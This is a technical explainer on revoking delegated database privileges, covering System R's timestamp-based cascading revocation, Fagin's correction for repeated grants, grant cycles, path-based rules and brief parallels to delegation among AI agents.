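# Revoking delegated authority: cascading revocation in databases, role-based systems and AI agents

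## Granting, delegating and revoking authority in computer systems

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which users and programs may do what. The system checks each request to read a file, change a record or run a program against recorded permissions, then allows or refuses it. Many systems let the holder of a permission pass it on to someone else (delegation) and let the giver take it back later (revocation). Revocation is simple unless the holder has already passed the permission on, in which case the system needs a rule for who else loses it. Database designers have been proposing such rules since the 1970s.

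Much of this work goes back to System R, a relational database (one that keeps its data in tables of rows and columns) that IBM was developing at its San Jose research laboratory. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) described how System R's users would share tables and withdraw that access. According to Bertino and Sandhu, in *Database Security*, this model strongly influenced later commercial databases and included the first form of the grant and revoke commands in SQL, the standard database language.

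### One table and three users

A privilege is permission to perform one kind of action on one object. In System R, the privileges on a table included reading, inserting, deleting and updating rows, and dropping the table, which means deleting all of it. Suppose user A creates a table called EMPLOYEE, which lists each employee's name, salary, manager and department. A owns the table, and at first nobody else can do anything with it.

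A uses the GRANT command to share the table. The party that gives a privilege is the grantor, and the party that receives it is the grantee. An ordinary grant lets the grantee use the privilege but not pass it on, so System R refuses the command if B tries to grant it to someone else. To give B the right to pass it on, called the grant option, A must add the words WITH GRANT OPTION. B can then give others both the privilege and the grant option.

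Griffiths and Wade illustrate this with three grants, which in slightly altered lettering run as follows:

1. A grants B the read and insert privileges, with the grant option.
2. A grants C the read privilege, with the grant option.
3. B grants C the read and insert privileges, without the grant option.

C can now read the table and insert rows. C can also let other people read it, because A gave C that right. But C cannot let anyone else insert rows, because C got the insert privilege only from B, who withheld the grant option. B may not know that C can pass on the read privilege.

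A grant graph represents each user as a point and each grant as an arrow from grantor to grantee. Drawing a separate graph for each privilege is easiest. The graph for inserting is a chain from A to B to C. The graph for reading has the same two arrows and a third directly from A to C, so two routes lead to C. Every route starts at A, which is the root of the graph, meaning the party whose authority comes from no other party's grant. Some papers call the root the "source of authority".

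B could give C the insert privilege only because A had earlier given it to B with the grant option, so A's grant supports B's. In *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) define one grant as supporting another if it was made earlier, covers the same privilege on the same table, carries the grant option, and was given to the user who made the other grant. They require every grant to be at the end of a chain of supporting grants that begins with the table's owner. Without this requirement, a grant could remain after its grantor had lost all authority over the table, and nobody could then revoke it, because their model lets only the grantor revoke a grant.

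### Who may grant

None of this arises if a single administrator grants all privileges, which Samarati and de Capitani di Vimercati (2001), in *Access Control*, call centralized administration. They distinguish it from ownership, in which each object's owner grants and revokes access to it, and from decentralized administration, in which the owner can also let others grant access. With a central administrator, every arrow in the grant graph starts at the same point and no grantee has outgoing arrows, so a revocation removes only one arrow. The same is true if only owners can grant. Samarati and de Capitani di Vimercati write that kind of revocation as a two-line command that checks whether the requester owns the file and, if so, deletes one entry from the list of who may do what.

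System R had no central database administrator in the usual sense. Any user could receive permission to create tables, and a table's creator controlled access to it and decided whether others could grant access too. Letting others grant access spares the owner from handling every request, but it complicates revocation and makes it harder for the owner to track who can access the data.

Bertino and Sandhu report that most commercial databases adopted ownership-based administration, in which the owner is in charge and can delegate. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, still relies on ownership and the GRANT command, but it allows owners to grant less. Griffiths and Wade listed dropping a table among the privileges that a user could grant. In PostgreSQL, the right to modify or destroy an object comes with owning it and cannot be granted by itself, according to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*,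 a copy of the relevant chapter of the PostgreSQL manual.

### What a revocation has to settle

To carry out a grant, the system checks that the grantor holds the grant option and then adds an arrow. If System R had only needed to handle grants, two rows for each user and table would have been enough, one for the privileges the user could pass on and one for the rest. But users could revoke only the privileges they themselves had granted, so the system also had to record who made each grant. This required up to two rows for every combination of grantee, table and grantor.

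Suppose A now revokes both privileges from B. Griffiths and Wade held that the outcome should be the same as if A had never made the grant. B's grant of the insert privilege to C would then have failed, and since C received that privilege from B alone, C can no longer insert rows. This is called cascading revocation, and System R carried it out with an algorithm that compared the times at which users had made their grants.

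Samarati and de Capitani di Vimercati describe two other answers to the same question. In one, C keeps the privilege and the database records A as its grantor, as though A had granted it to C directly. In the other, an option in the 1999 version of the SQL standard, the database rejects A's command if carrying it out would delete anybody else's grant. All of these rules avoid leaving C with a privilege that nobody can withdraw.

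C can still read EMPLOYEE, however, because A also granted C the read privilege directly. In System R, a user who loses one grant of a privilege keeps the privilege if they also hold it from an independent source, meaning one whose authority does not depend on the revoked grant. B could also still read EMPLOYEE if another authorized user had granted B the read privilege before A's revocation.

This rule prevents A from undoing someone else's decision. But A may want B kept away from the table altogether, and revoking A's own grant does not guarantee that. Griffiths and Wade also acknowledged that A cannot see the grants B holds from other people, and so cannot predict whether the users B granted the privilege to will keep it.

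Even if B loses the read privilege, C can restore it immediately, by mistake or as a favour, because C still holds the privilege from A with the grant option. Most databases refuse any access for which they find no grant, but Bertino and colleagues point out that the lack of a grant does not prevent someone from issuing one later. When several users can administer the same table, none of them can be certain of keeping a particular person out. Bertino and colleagues proposed a recorded denial, called a negative authorization, which overrides any grant of the same privilege while the denial remains in place.

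Revocation also has to deal with whatever B created using the privilege, which in System R chiefly meant views. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. For example, B might define a view that shows only the names and salaries of employees in the toy department, and grant a fourth user, D, permission to read it. D can then see those rows without holding any privilege on EMPLOYEE itself, because the system evaluates the view under the authority of B, who defined it.

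If A revokes B's privileges and B has none left on the EMPLOYEE table, System R deletes the view, along with every grant of it and every view built on it. D then loses access despite never having dealt with A. If B still has some privilege on EMPLOYEE, System R keeps the view and recalculates what B may do with it. Similarly, an application program that relies on the revoked privilege stops working.

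### A change of post and an abuse of trust

The right answers depend a good deal on why A is revoking. According to Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, it makes sense to keep the permissions granted by an employee who is moving to another position in the company, but to delete those granted by a user who has abused his rights and whom A no longer trusts.

Bertino and colleagues described what goes wrong when an employee is promoted and the database supports only cascading revocation. Administrators withdraw the privileges that belonged to her old job. The cascade then deletes every grant she made using those privileges, and every grant the recipients made in turn. Nothing was wrong with these grants, but someone has to issue them all again, and programs fail in the meantime. The promotion is also no reason to remove privileges that other people gave her for other work,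 or to stop anyone from giving her an old privilege again, for example so that she can help her successor for a week.

Nearly all of this is reversed when the reason for revocation is abuse of trust. The abuser may have granted the privilege to an accomplice, so leaving those grants in force could leave a way back in. A privilege from an independent source is as open to misuse as the one A revoked, and a colleague who has not heard about the abuse might restore what A took away. Views are also suspect, because they continue to show data to whomever the abuser chose. But some of the abuser's grants will have gone to people doing ordinary work, and cascading removes their access too. The reason for a revocation is a good guide to which rule to use, but not to which of the abuser's grants deserve to survive.

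The software also cannot determine the reason for a revocation. In System R, a REVOKE command specified only the privileges, the table and the users. A database with one fixed rule will therefore handle one of the two cases badly, so Bertino and colleagues wanted databases to offer both cascading and non-cascading revocation and let the person issuing the command choose. Later researchers classified the possible rules by propagation (whether C is affected), dominance (whether grants from other parties survive) and resilience (whether a new grant to B can take effect). This classification does not cover views and programs.

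Organizations can also handle a change of post by granting privileges to roles instead of individuals. A role is a named set of privileges that goes with a job or task, such as processing orders. Users receive the privileges when they become members of the role and lose them when their membership ends. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalized the idea in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004, according to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a page from the US standards institute NIST. When an employee changes post, the administrator ends one membership and starts another, without changing the privileges attached to either role. If members can delegate the role itself, however, a member's departure still raises the question of whether the people they delegated it to should keep it, so Bertino and Sandhu's claim that roles make complicated revocations unnecessary is too strong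 for such systems.

The same questions now arise with AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by using tools and other software. Under the scheme in *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a person delegates authority to an agent, which may delegate part of it to another agent. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) consider an agent C with delegations from two other agents, A and B. If A withdraws its delegation and the policy requires only one valid chain, C keeps its authority through B, much as C in the database could still read EMPLOYEE. Delegations between agents can also cross between organizations, and a revocation that reaches only the agents in the first organization's records will miss those further down the chain. Work that an agent has started can also continue after its authority is revoked. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang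 (2026) describe an agent that has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. The controller stops the agent and revokes its credential, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

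## System R's timestamp algorithm and its correction

In 1976 Griffiths and Wade defined what a revocation in System R should achieve and gave a procedure for doing it. In 1978 Ronald Fagin of IBM showed that the procedure could take away privileges that users should keep under their definition, and he published a correction. The error arises when one user makes the same grant to another user twice.

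### As if the grant had never been made

Take a single privilege on a single table, and list the grants of it in order of time as G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ. Suppose someone then revokes the grant Gᵢ. Griffiths and Wade require the system's record of permissions to be identical to the record it would hold after this sequence:

G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁, Gᵢ₊₁, …, Gₙ

This is the original history without Gᵢ. In effect, the system reruns it from the beginning. Later grants that depended on Gᵢ fail, and all the others succeed as they did before.

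The definition applies only to the record of permissions. If B inserted rows into a table before losing the insert privilege, the rows stay. Griffiths and Wade also said they were not trying to stop an authorized user from copying data into a table that unauthorized people could read, so revocation does not affect existing copies.

Because the rerun keeps the original order, a grant fails if its grantor did not yet hold the privilege. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Griffith-Wade Scheme* give an example. A, who owns the table, grants B the read and insert privileges with the grant option. B then grants X the read and delete privileges. X receives only the read privilege, because B never had the delete privilege. If B issues the command before A does, X receives nothing, and B would have to issue it again after A's grant for X to receive the read privilege.

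In the Purdue example, System R carries out part of B's command and ignores the rest. Griffiths and Wade explain in a footnote that they decided against rejecting the whole command because of their definition of revocation. Suppose A grants B the read and insert privileges with the grant option, B passes both to C in one command, and A later revokes only the insert privilege. In the rerun, B holds only the read privilege but still issues a command that includes both. If the system rejected such commands, C would lose the read privilege as well, although nobody had revoked it. System R instead grants whichever privileges the grantor is entitled to grant, so C loses only the insert privilege.

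Under this definition, a user keeps a revoked privilege if an independent source also granted it. Suppose A grants X read, insert and update privileges, B grants X read and update, and A then revokes insert and update. X loses only insert, because B's grant of update still succeeds in the rerun.

The formula leaves out one grant, Gᵢ, but a REVOKE command can match several. For example, A may have granted B the read privilege on EMPLOYEE three times, and a command to revoke that privilege from B does not identify a particular grant. In the Purdue University slides, the formula applies only where a single grant matches the command, and one REVOKE command removes all the repeated grants. Bertino and colleagues likewise allow one revocation to cover several grants from the same grantor to the same user. The rerun therefore leaves out every grant that matches the command, because otherwise B could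 still hold the privilege from A after A had revoked it.

### What the SYSAUTH table records

A system could apply the definition literally by logging every GRANT command and rerunning the log after each revocation, but the work would grow with the length of the log, even when a revocation affected only two or three people. Griffiths and Wade wanted to get the same result by examining only the grants near the revoked one, which required storing the right facts about each grant.

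System R kept its permissions in a table called SYSAUTH. Each row recorded a user, a table the user could access, whether it was a stored table or a view, and whether the user could pass on the privileges in that row. Each privilege, such as READ, INSERT and DELETE, had its own column. The UPDATE column contained ALL, NONE or SOME, because a user might have permission to change only some columns of a table. For SOME, the system looked up the permitted columns in a second table, SYSCOLAUTH.

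In the simplest version of SYSAUTH, each privilege column contains a Y or an N, which is enough to check whether a user may read a table. To support revocation, Griffiths and Wade added the grantor's name to each row, so a user has separate rows for each grantor.

They also replaced each Y (yes) with the time of the grant and each N (no) with a zero. When someone revokes X's privilege, the system uses these timestamps to help decide what to do about the grants X has made to other people. Checking whether X still holds the privilege from somebody else is not enough, because that person may have received it through X. Even an independent grant doesn't justify X's earlier grants. If X granted the privilege to Y on Monday and received it from C on Tuesday, C's grant cannot have entitled X to make the grant on Monday.

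The timestamps can come from a clock or a counter, as long as they always increase and no two GRANT commands share a timestamp. Privileges that a user grants in the same command have the same timestamp.

### The REVOKE procedure

The procedure takes four inputs: the grantee losing the privilege, the privilege, the table, and the grantor revoking it. It has three steps.

1. In the row for this grantee, table and grantor, set the privilege's timestamp to zero. This deletes the grant.
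2. Find the earliest time at which the grantee received the same privilege, with the grant option, in any grant that remains. Call this time *m*. If no such grant remains, *m* is the current time.
3. Look up every grant of this privilege on this table that the grantee made to other users. For each one with a timestamp earlier than *m*, run the whole procedure again, with the grantee now in the role of grantor.

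If a user has no remaining grants that carry the grant option, the procedure sets *m* to the current time. Every grant that user made has an earlier timestamp, so the procedure revokes them all. Grants the user received without the grant option do not count towards *m*, because they never entitled the user to pass the privilege on. For the same reason, the procedure can stop after the first step if the revoked grant did not carry the grant option.

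Anyone implementing the printed procedure needs to add a check for zeros. A zero in SYSAUTH means that there is no grant, but zero is also earlier than any *m*. The procedure explicitly ignores zeros when it looks for *m* but not when it goes through the grantee's own grants, so it would try to revoke grants that do not exist.

At each step, the procedure compares the times at which one user received the privilege with the times at which that user granted it to others. It never traces a chain of grants back to the table's owner. This works because every grant had earlier support before the revocation, so the procedure only needs to check grants made by users who have just lost a grant they had received. The third step repeats the check for those users until there are no more grants to delete.

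Griffiths and Wade illustrate the procedure with four grants on the EMPLOYEE table. A, B and C each grant some privileges to X with the grant option, and X grants privileges to Y.

| Grantee | Grantor | READ | INSERT | DELETE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| X | B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Y | X | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| X | C | 30 | 0 | 30 |

At time 35, B revokes everything it granted to X. The system deletes B's row, which leaves X with the read privilege from A at time 15 and from C at time 30, the insert privilege from A at 15, and the delete privilege from C at 30. For reading and inserting, *m* is 15. X granted both privileges to Y later, at 25, so Y keeps them. For deleting, *m* is 30. X granted that privilege to Y earlier, at 25, so the procedure runs again and removes it from Y. If Y had passed the delete privilege to someone else, the system would revoke that grant too, because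 Y has no other source for it.

Rerunning the history without B's grant gives the same answer. When X makes its grant to Y at time 25, X holds only the read and insert privileges from A, so Y receives only those. X receives the delete privilege from C at time 30, after that grant.

The outcome is still rather odd. X loses nothing, because A and C together supply all three privileges. Y loses the delete privilege, although X still holds it and can still grant it. X can grant it to Y again with a single command, but that would not restore any grants that Y had made. If C had made its grant at time 24 instead of 30, Y would have lost nothing either.

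If A revokes instead of B, both X and Y lose the insert privilege, since only A had granted it to X. Y keeps the read and delete privileges because B had granted them to X at time 20. If C revokes instead, neither X nor Y loses any privileges.

Some database designers apparently found the dependence on timing too strict. Other lecture slides from Purdue University describe variants that ignore the timestamps to avoid cascades. In these variants, a user's grants survive as long as the user holds the same privilege from anyone, however recently it was granted. Y would then keep the delete privilege. Ignoring timestamps is less disruptive, but it departs from the definition, and on its own it does not detect when two users hold a privilege only because they granted it to each other.

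### When someone makes the same grant twice

Each row of SYSAUTH has one timestamp for each privilege, and repeating a grant does not create another row. If B grants C the read privilege on a table at time 2 and repeats the grant at time 5, the system can store only one of the two times.

Griffiths and Wade thought it clear that the system should keep the earlier one. In their design, the second grant has no effect on SYSAUTH. From C's point of view this seems right, since C could already do everything that the second grant allows. The trouble appears when someone revokes a privilege further up the chain. Suppose users make the following grants of one privilege on A's table, all with the grant option:

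1. A grants it to B.
2. B grants it to C.
3. A grants it to D.
4. D grants it to B.
5. B grants it to C again.

A then revokes the privilege from B. The procedure deletes the grant that A made to B at time 1. B still holds the privilege from D, who granted it at time 4, so *m* is 4. The only record of B's grants to C has the timestamp 2. Since 2 is earlier than 4, the procedure deletes that grant, and C loses the privilege.

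By the definition, C should have kept the privilege. If A had never granted it to B, B's grant at time 2 would have failed, but the grant at time 5 would have given C the privilege, because B had received it from D by then. D's authority comes from A through a separate grant that A has not revoked. The procedure goes wrong only because the system ignored the grant at time 5 when B made it.

Fagin reported this kind of error, showing by example that the original mechanism might wrongly forbid a user to use or grant a privilege. In the history above, C can do neither. If C had granted the privilege to other people after time 5, they would lose it as well. B could grant it to C a third time, but somebody would first have to notice the problem, and C would then have to repeat every grant to the others.

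The second grant can matter only if B received the privilege again, with the grant option, between the two grants to C. Otherwise, the same earlier grants support both of B's grants to C, so a revocation removes both or neither, and the later grant adds nothing. The harmful case might arise when a project manager gives a colleague access to some data and later receives authority over the same data from a second department. The manager then runs the second department's standard set of GRANT commands, which includes one for the same colleague. When the first department withdraws the manager's authority, the colleague loses access, even though the second department's arrangements have not changed.

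Ignoring some grants can make the procedure delete too much, but it cannot make the procedure keep a grant that the definition would delete, because every grant in SYSAUTH was actually made and the procedure keeps only those with earlier support within SYSAUTH. Deleting too much is the less dangerous mistake for the owner of confidential data, but it interrupts people's access when no one intended it, and they may find the cause hard to trace.

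Keeping the later timestamp does not work either. Griffiths and Wade rejected it because a revocation might then remove legitimate grants, and the following example shows that they were right. Suppose every grant carries the grant option. A grants a privilege to B at time 1, B grants it to C at time 2, and C grants it to E at time 3. At time 4, B repeats the grant to C, and the system changes that grant's timestamp from 2 to 4. At time 5, A also grants the privilege directly to C.

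A now revokes the direct grant to C. This should affect nobody else, because C and E both had the privilege before A made that grant. But C's earliest remaining grant is the one from B, with timestamp 4. C's grant to E has timestamp 3, so the procedure deletes it. E loses the privilege because B repeated a grant to C and A revoked one that E never depended on.

Keeping the later timestamp can also cause the opposite mistake, and leave someone with a privilege that the definition would remove. One more history brings this out. Again every grant carries the grant option:

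1. A grants the privilege to B.
2. B grants it to C.
3. C grants it to E.
4. A grants it to D.
5. D grants it to B.
6. B grants it to C again.

A then revokes the privilege from B. Without A's grant, B could not have granted the privilege to C at time 2, so C could not have granted it to E at time 3. B's grant to C at time 6 is still valid, because B has had the privilege from D since time 5. C should therefore keep the privilege, and E should lose it.

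If the system has kept only the later timestamp, it records B's grant to C at time 6. B's earliest remaining receipt is at time 5, so the grant to C survives. The procedure then stops without examining the grants that C made. E keeps the privilege, although C was not entitled to grant it at time 3. The table compares this outcome with the alternatives.

| Which of B's grants to C the system stores | C | E |
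|---|---|---|
| Only the earlier one, at time 2 | Loses the privilege | Loses the privilege |
| Only the later one, at time 6 | Keeps the privilege | Keeps the privilege |
| Both | Keeps the privilege | Loses the privilege |
| Result that the definition requires | Keeps the privilege | Loses the privilege |

The system needs more than one timestamp here because it has to record both that C's authority at time 3 depended on A's grant to B and that C has had independent authority since time 6.

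### Storing every grant

Fagin's remedy was to store every grant. A grant graph for System R could have at most two arrows from B to C, one for a grant with the grant option and one for a grant without it. Fagin allowed any number of arrows of each type, each with its own timestamp. In SYSAUTH, a repeated grant would add a new row instead of leaving the old row as it was.

The revocation procedure must also change slightly. When A revokes the privilege from B, the system deletes all of A's grants of that privilege to B. It must then consider each of B's own grants separately and delete only those with timestamps earlier than *m*. If it deleted every grant from B to C as soon as one of them lost its support, storing the repeats would achieve nothing. Whenever the system deletes one of C's receipts, it must also check C's own grants, even if C has other receipts left, because the earliest remaining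 receipt may be later than some of those grants.

In the six-grant history, the system first deletes A's grant to B at time 1. B's earliest remaining receipt is at time 5, so the system deletes B's grant to C at time 2 and keeps the one at time 6. Since C has lost a receipt, the system then checks C's grants. C's earliest remaining receipt is at time 6, so the system deletes C's grant to E at time 3. C keeps the privilege and E loses it, as the definition requires.

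Fagin proved that his modified mechanism is correct by Griffiths and Wade's definition, meaning that it deletes exactly the grants that would have failed in the rerun. A fairly short argument shows why this holds once the system stores every grant.

The procedure never deletes a grant that would have succeeded in the rerun. If it did, one of these wrongly deleted grants would have the earliest timestamp. The user who made that grant, U, cannot be the table's owner, whose grants need no support. Since the grant would have succeeded in the rerun, U must have received the privilege earlier, with the grant option, through another grant that would also have succeeded. The procedure deletes a grant by U only when no earlier grant of the privilege to U with the grant option remains, so it must already have wrongly deleted this supporting grant. But the supporting grant has an earlier timestamp than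 the earliest wrongly deleted grant, which is a contradiction.

The procedure also deletes every grant it should. Whenever it deletes a grant, it checks all the grants that the recipient made, so when it stops, every remaining grant was made either by the owner or by someone with an earlier remaining grant to support it. We can therefore trace a path back from any remaining grant through the grants that support it. The timestamps get smaller at each step, so the path never repeats a grant. Because there are only finitely many grants, the path has to end, and it can end only at the owner. Every grant on the path would therefore have succeeded in the rerun. The procedure itself must also stop, because each repetition deletes at least one grant.

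The two faulty ways of recording repeated grants invalidate different parts of this argument. If the system stores only the earlier timestamp, the grant that U relied on may be missing from the record, and the procedure can delete too much. If the system replaces the earlier timestamp with the later one, it removes the support for grants that C made between the two times, without checking those grants. They then have no earlier support in the record even before any revocation, and a later revocation may wrongly delete or keep them.

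Bertino and colleagues later expressed the definition in terms of sets, without describing a procedure. They treat each grant as a list of six items: the recipient, the privilege, the table, the time, the grantor, and whether the grant carries the grant option. The definition handles repeated grants because grants that differ only in time count as separate grants. They represent the owner's authority as a grant from the system, made when the owner created the table, so that every chain of supporting grants has a starting point.

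They call the set of all current grants AS, and the set of grants that match the REVOKE command REV. A further set, CREV, contains every grant whose chains all pass through at least one member of REV. The set of grants after the revocation is then:

AS − REV − CREV

In the five-grant history, REV contains only A's grant to B at time 1. The only chain supporting B's grant to C at time 2 includes that grant, so B's grant belongs to CREV and is revoked. B's grant to C at time 5 stays because it has a second supporting chain, from A to D at time 3 and from D to B at time 4, that contains nothing from REV.

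The correction requires some extra storage, but a system need not keep every repeated grant. A repeated grant from B to C is worth keeping only if B received the privilege again, with the grant option, after the previous grant to C. The system could safely discard the other repeats, so it would never need to store more grants from B to C than B has itself received. For example, a program that issues the same GRANT command for B every night would add nothing to the record unless B had received the privilege again, with the grant option, since the last run.

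*A Decentralized Temporal Authorization Model* (Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, 1996) applies recursive revocation to permissions with start and end times, restoring the state that would have existed without the revoked grant. It credits Griffiths and Wade with proposing recursive revocation and Fagin with defining it formally. In its example, Ann allows Bob to read a file from time 50 to 200, and Ellen allows him to read it from time 80 to 150. Both give him the grant option. Bob allows Chris to read it from time 55 to 180.

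Ann then revokes Bob's access for times 60 to 200. Bob can now rely on Ann only from 50 to 59, and on Ellen from 80 to 150. The system therefore splits Bob's grant to Chris into two grants, from 55 to 59 and from 80 to 150. Chris had also used the privilege to deny David access from 60 to 70. Chris no longer has authority over that period, so the system deletes the denial. Under this rule, a revocation can shorten, divide or delete a grant.

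The algorithm must store repeated grants because it requires each grant to have *earlier* support. Under a rule that ignored the order of events, one arrow of each type between two users would be enough. *ResidualAuth* (2026), which examines what language agents must preserve about authority when others can revoke their delegations, includes a rule of this kind. After each change, the system deletes every grant whose grantor it can no longer reach by following arrows from the root. In the six-grant history, this rule leaves a path from A through D, B and C to E, so C and E keep the privilege, however many times B granted it to C. The record is simpler, but E keeps a privilege that C could grant at time 3 only because of authority that A has since withdrawn.

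## Cycles and several independent grantors

System R needs timestamps because a simpler test, which Griffiths and Wade rejected, fails when grants form a cycle, so that following the grants from one user leads back to that user. Under that test, when A revokes a privilege from X, the system would check whether X still holds the same privilege from somebody else. If so, X's own grants would stay in force. If not, the system would revoke them and check each recipient in the same way.

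### Users who grant to each other

Suppose A owns a table and grants a privilege on it to X. X grants the privilege to Y, and Y grants it back to X, all with the grant option. A then revokes its grant to X. X still holds the privilege from Y, so the test leaves X's grant to Y in place, and Y still holds the privilege from X. Both can still use the table and let others use it, although all their authority came from a grant that A has withdrawn.

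Another REVOKE command from A would not help, because System R lets users revoke only the grants they made themselves, and A's only grant is already gone. X or Y would have to break the cycle. Users might create a cycle deliberately to protect themselves against revocation, or by accident, for example if Y grants the privilege to a list of colleagues that includes X.

Griffiths and Wade contrast this with a case where X's other grant comes from an independent source. Suppose A had also granted the privilege to C, and C had granted it to X. X again has one grant left after A's revocation, but should now keep the privilege. The outcome depends on where the remaining grant's authority comes from, so counting X's remaining grants cannot distinguish the two cases.

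After a revocation, X should keep the privilege only if at least one chain of grants from X back to the table's creator avoids the revoked grant. This agrees with Griffiths and Wade's definition, under which the result must be the same as if the revoker had never made that grant. However, they describe a correct algorithm as one that in effect traces every chain and lets X keep the privilege only if at least one avoids the revoker. Taken literally, that test would take the privilege from X whenever the revoker is the table's creator, even if X has an independent grant from C, because every chain passes through the creator.

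Counting is enough if the graph has no cycles. From any user who still holds the privilege, we can trace back to a grantor, then to that person's grantor, and so on. Without cycles, this path never reaches the same user twice, so it must end at the owner. In a PostgreSQL mailing-list discussion, one developer believed that the database only checked whether a user had any sources left for a privilege, and pointed out that this works only without cycles. Another participant did not want to deal with circular grants at all.

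A system that relies on counting therefore has to reject any grant that would complete a cycle, including some useful ones. If C grants the privilege to Y, for example, Y has authority that does not depend on X. Y might reasonably want to grant the privilege to X, so that X would still have it if A withdrew. The system would reject this grant because X has already granted the privilege to Y.

### How timestamps remove a cycle

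The REVOKE procedure in System R accepts cycles and removes them when they lose their support. Griffiths and Wade illustrate this with a cycle between X and Y and a further grant from X to Z. With suitable times filled in, the grants are:

- A grants the privilege to X at time 5.
- X grants it to Y at time 10.
- Y grants it to X at time 15.
- X grants it to Z at time 20.

When A revokes its grant to X, the procedure needs three passes:

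1. X's earliest remaining receipt is the grant from Y at time 15. X's grant to Y is older than that, so the system deletes it. X's grant to Z is more recent, so it stays for now.
2. Y no longer holds the privilege from anyone, so the system deletes Y's grant to X.
3. X has now lost its last receipt, and the system deletes X's grant to Z.

Only A still has the privilege. After the first pass, Y's grant to X still seemed to justify X's grant to Z, and the system did not detect that this was wrong until it returned to X.

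This procedure revokes any cycle of grants that is cut off from the owner, because the earliest grant in the cycle would need an earlier one to support it, and there is none.

### The eight-grant example

Bertino and colleagues use a larger example, in which one user has two independent grantors. The only privilege is reading a table T, and every grant carries the grant option. Grant 1 represents A's authority as the owner.

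| Grant | Time | Grantor | Grantee | Supported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | The system | A | – |
| 2 | 20 | A | B | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | A | C | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | B | D | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | D | E | 4 |
| 6 | 60 | C | D | 3 |
| 7 | 70 | D | F | 4 and 6 |
| 8 | 80 | E | G | 5 |

The last column follows from their definition of support. All eight grants cover the same privilege and carry the grant option, so a grant supports every later grant made by its grantee.

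D made grant 5 at time 50, when D held the privilege only from B. Grant 6 came at time 60, too late to support grant 5. By time 70, D held the privilege from both B and C, so grant 7 has two supports.

The example contains nine chains of supporting grants, all beginning with grant 1. Two of them end at grant 7, one passing through grants 2 and 4 and the other through grants 3 and 6. Exactly one chain ends at each of the other grants.

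If B revokes the privilege from D, the set of grants that match the command (REV) contains only grant 4. The set of further grants that lose all their chains (CREV) contains grants 5 and 8, because the only chain to each runs through grant 4. Grant 7 is not in CREV because it also has a chain through C. Grants 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 remain. E and G lose access, but F keeps it, and so does D, even though B revoked the privilege from D.

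If C had revoked the privilege from D instead, grant 6 would have disappeared and nobody would have lost access, since B's earlier grant supports every grant D made. B and C otherwise have the same position in the graph, so the difference comes entirely from the order of their grants. If C had made its grant at time 45, E and G would also have kept their access after B's revocation.

### Earlier support or a present path

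E and G lose access although D still holds the privilege from C, with the grant option. D could immediately grant it to E again, and E could then grant it to G. A more lenient rule would make these new grants unnecessary by ignoring when grants were made and requiring only that a path from the owner still exists. After B's revocation, a path leads from A through C and D to E, and from there to G, so both E and G would keep the privilege.

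Purdue University's slides show essentially the same graph under other names, with and without timestamps. The users corresponding to E and G lose access when timestamps are used and keep it otherwise. The version without timestamps only checks for another grant, but it agrees with the path rule here because this graph has no cycles.

The path rule is common in teaching materials on SQL. Harvey Mudd College's *SQL Authorization* presents it with grant diagrams. The system deletes the revoked arrow, looks for paths from the owner to everyone else, and removes the privilege from anyone without such a path. Simon Fraser University teaches the same method and notes that it also handles cycles. It does so because a search that starts at the owner never reaches a group of users if no arrow leads into the group from outside, however many grants they have made to each other.

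A search from the owner removes cycles of grants that are cut off from the owner, even without timestamps. A footnote by Bertino and colleagues therefore goes too far in describing timestamps as necessary to prevent cycles. The same three researchers also published *A Non-Timestamped Authorization Model for Data Management Systems* in 1996. Timestamps do add a record of which authority a user could have relied on when making each grant.

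The path rule must distinguish grants with the grant option from grants without it. The Harvey Mudd College diagrams therefore give each user one point for the privilege alone and another for the privilege with the grant option. In one example, A grants a privilege to B with the grant option, and B grants it to C with the grant option. A also grants it directly to C without the grant option. When A revokes B's privilege, C keeps the privilege because of A's direct grant but can no longer pass it on.

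Suppose C had also granted the privilege to B before the revocation. If each user had only one point, the search would go from A to C to B, and B would keep the privilege even though C's only remaining grant does not allow C to grant anything. With two points per user, the path from A ends at the point for C's privilege alone, but C's grant to B starts from C's other point, so B correctly loses the privilege.

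Anyone who keeps a privilege under the time-ordered rule also keeps it under the path rule, because every chain of supporting grants is a path from the owner. The rules differ only when a user granted a privilege before receiving any of the grants that remain after the revocation. The time-ordered rule then deletes the grant that user made, while the path rule keeps it because the user still has authority from a later grant.

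This substitution can even protect the target of the revocation. In the cycle between X and Y, suppose that C, whose authority also comes from A but separately, grants the privilege to Y at time 18. A then revokes its own grant to X. Under the time-ordered rule, Y keeps the privilege because of C's grant, but Y's grant to X at time 15 is too early to depend on C's, so X and Z lose the privilege. Under the path rule, all three keep it, because a path still runs from A through C and Y to X, and on to Z. Y's grant to X originally relied on authority that came from X, but C's later grant now supports it independently of A's grant to X.

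If Y wants X to have the privilege, Y can now grant it again under either rule. The choice of rule matters more if Y made the original grant by mistake or has since forgotten it, because the time-ordered rule removes that grant while the path rule leaves it in force.

The path rule also changes what C is responsible for. In the eight-grant example, C had nothing to do with E's access when D granted it. After B's revocation, E and G have access only because C's grant to D remains, and if C revokes that grant, they lose access too. C may not know that either of them exists. Under the time-ordered rule, E and G lose access as soon as B withdraws the authority that D used, and D has to decide whether to grant access again using the authority from C.

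The time-ordered rule, however, interrupts work that someone still has the power to authorize. If E were running a program that needed table T, the program would fail until D noticed and reissued the grant. The path rule can also work from a simpler record. But a straightforward version may have to search the whole graph after a revocation, while the REVOKE procedure checks only users who have lost a grant.

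The path rule seems better for an organization that mainly wants to avoid interruptions. The time-ordered rule is better where someone must be able to show that each grantor had valid authority when making the grant. *ResidualAuth* applies a path rule to AI agents, where the same choice arises.

### When an independent grant defeats a revocation

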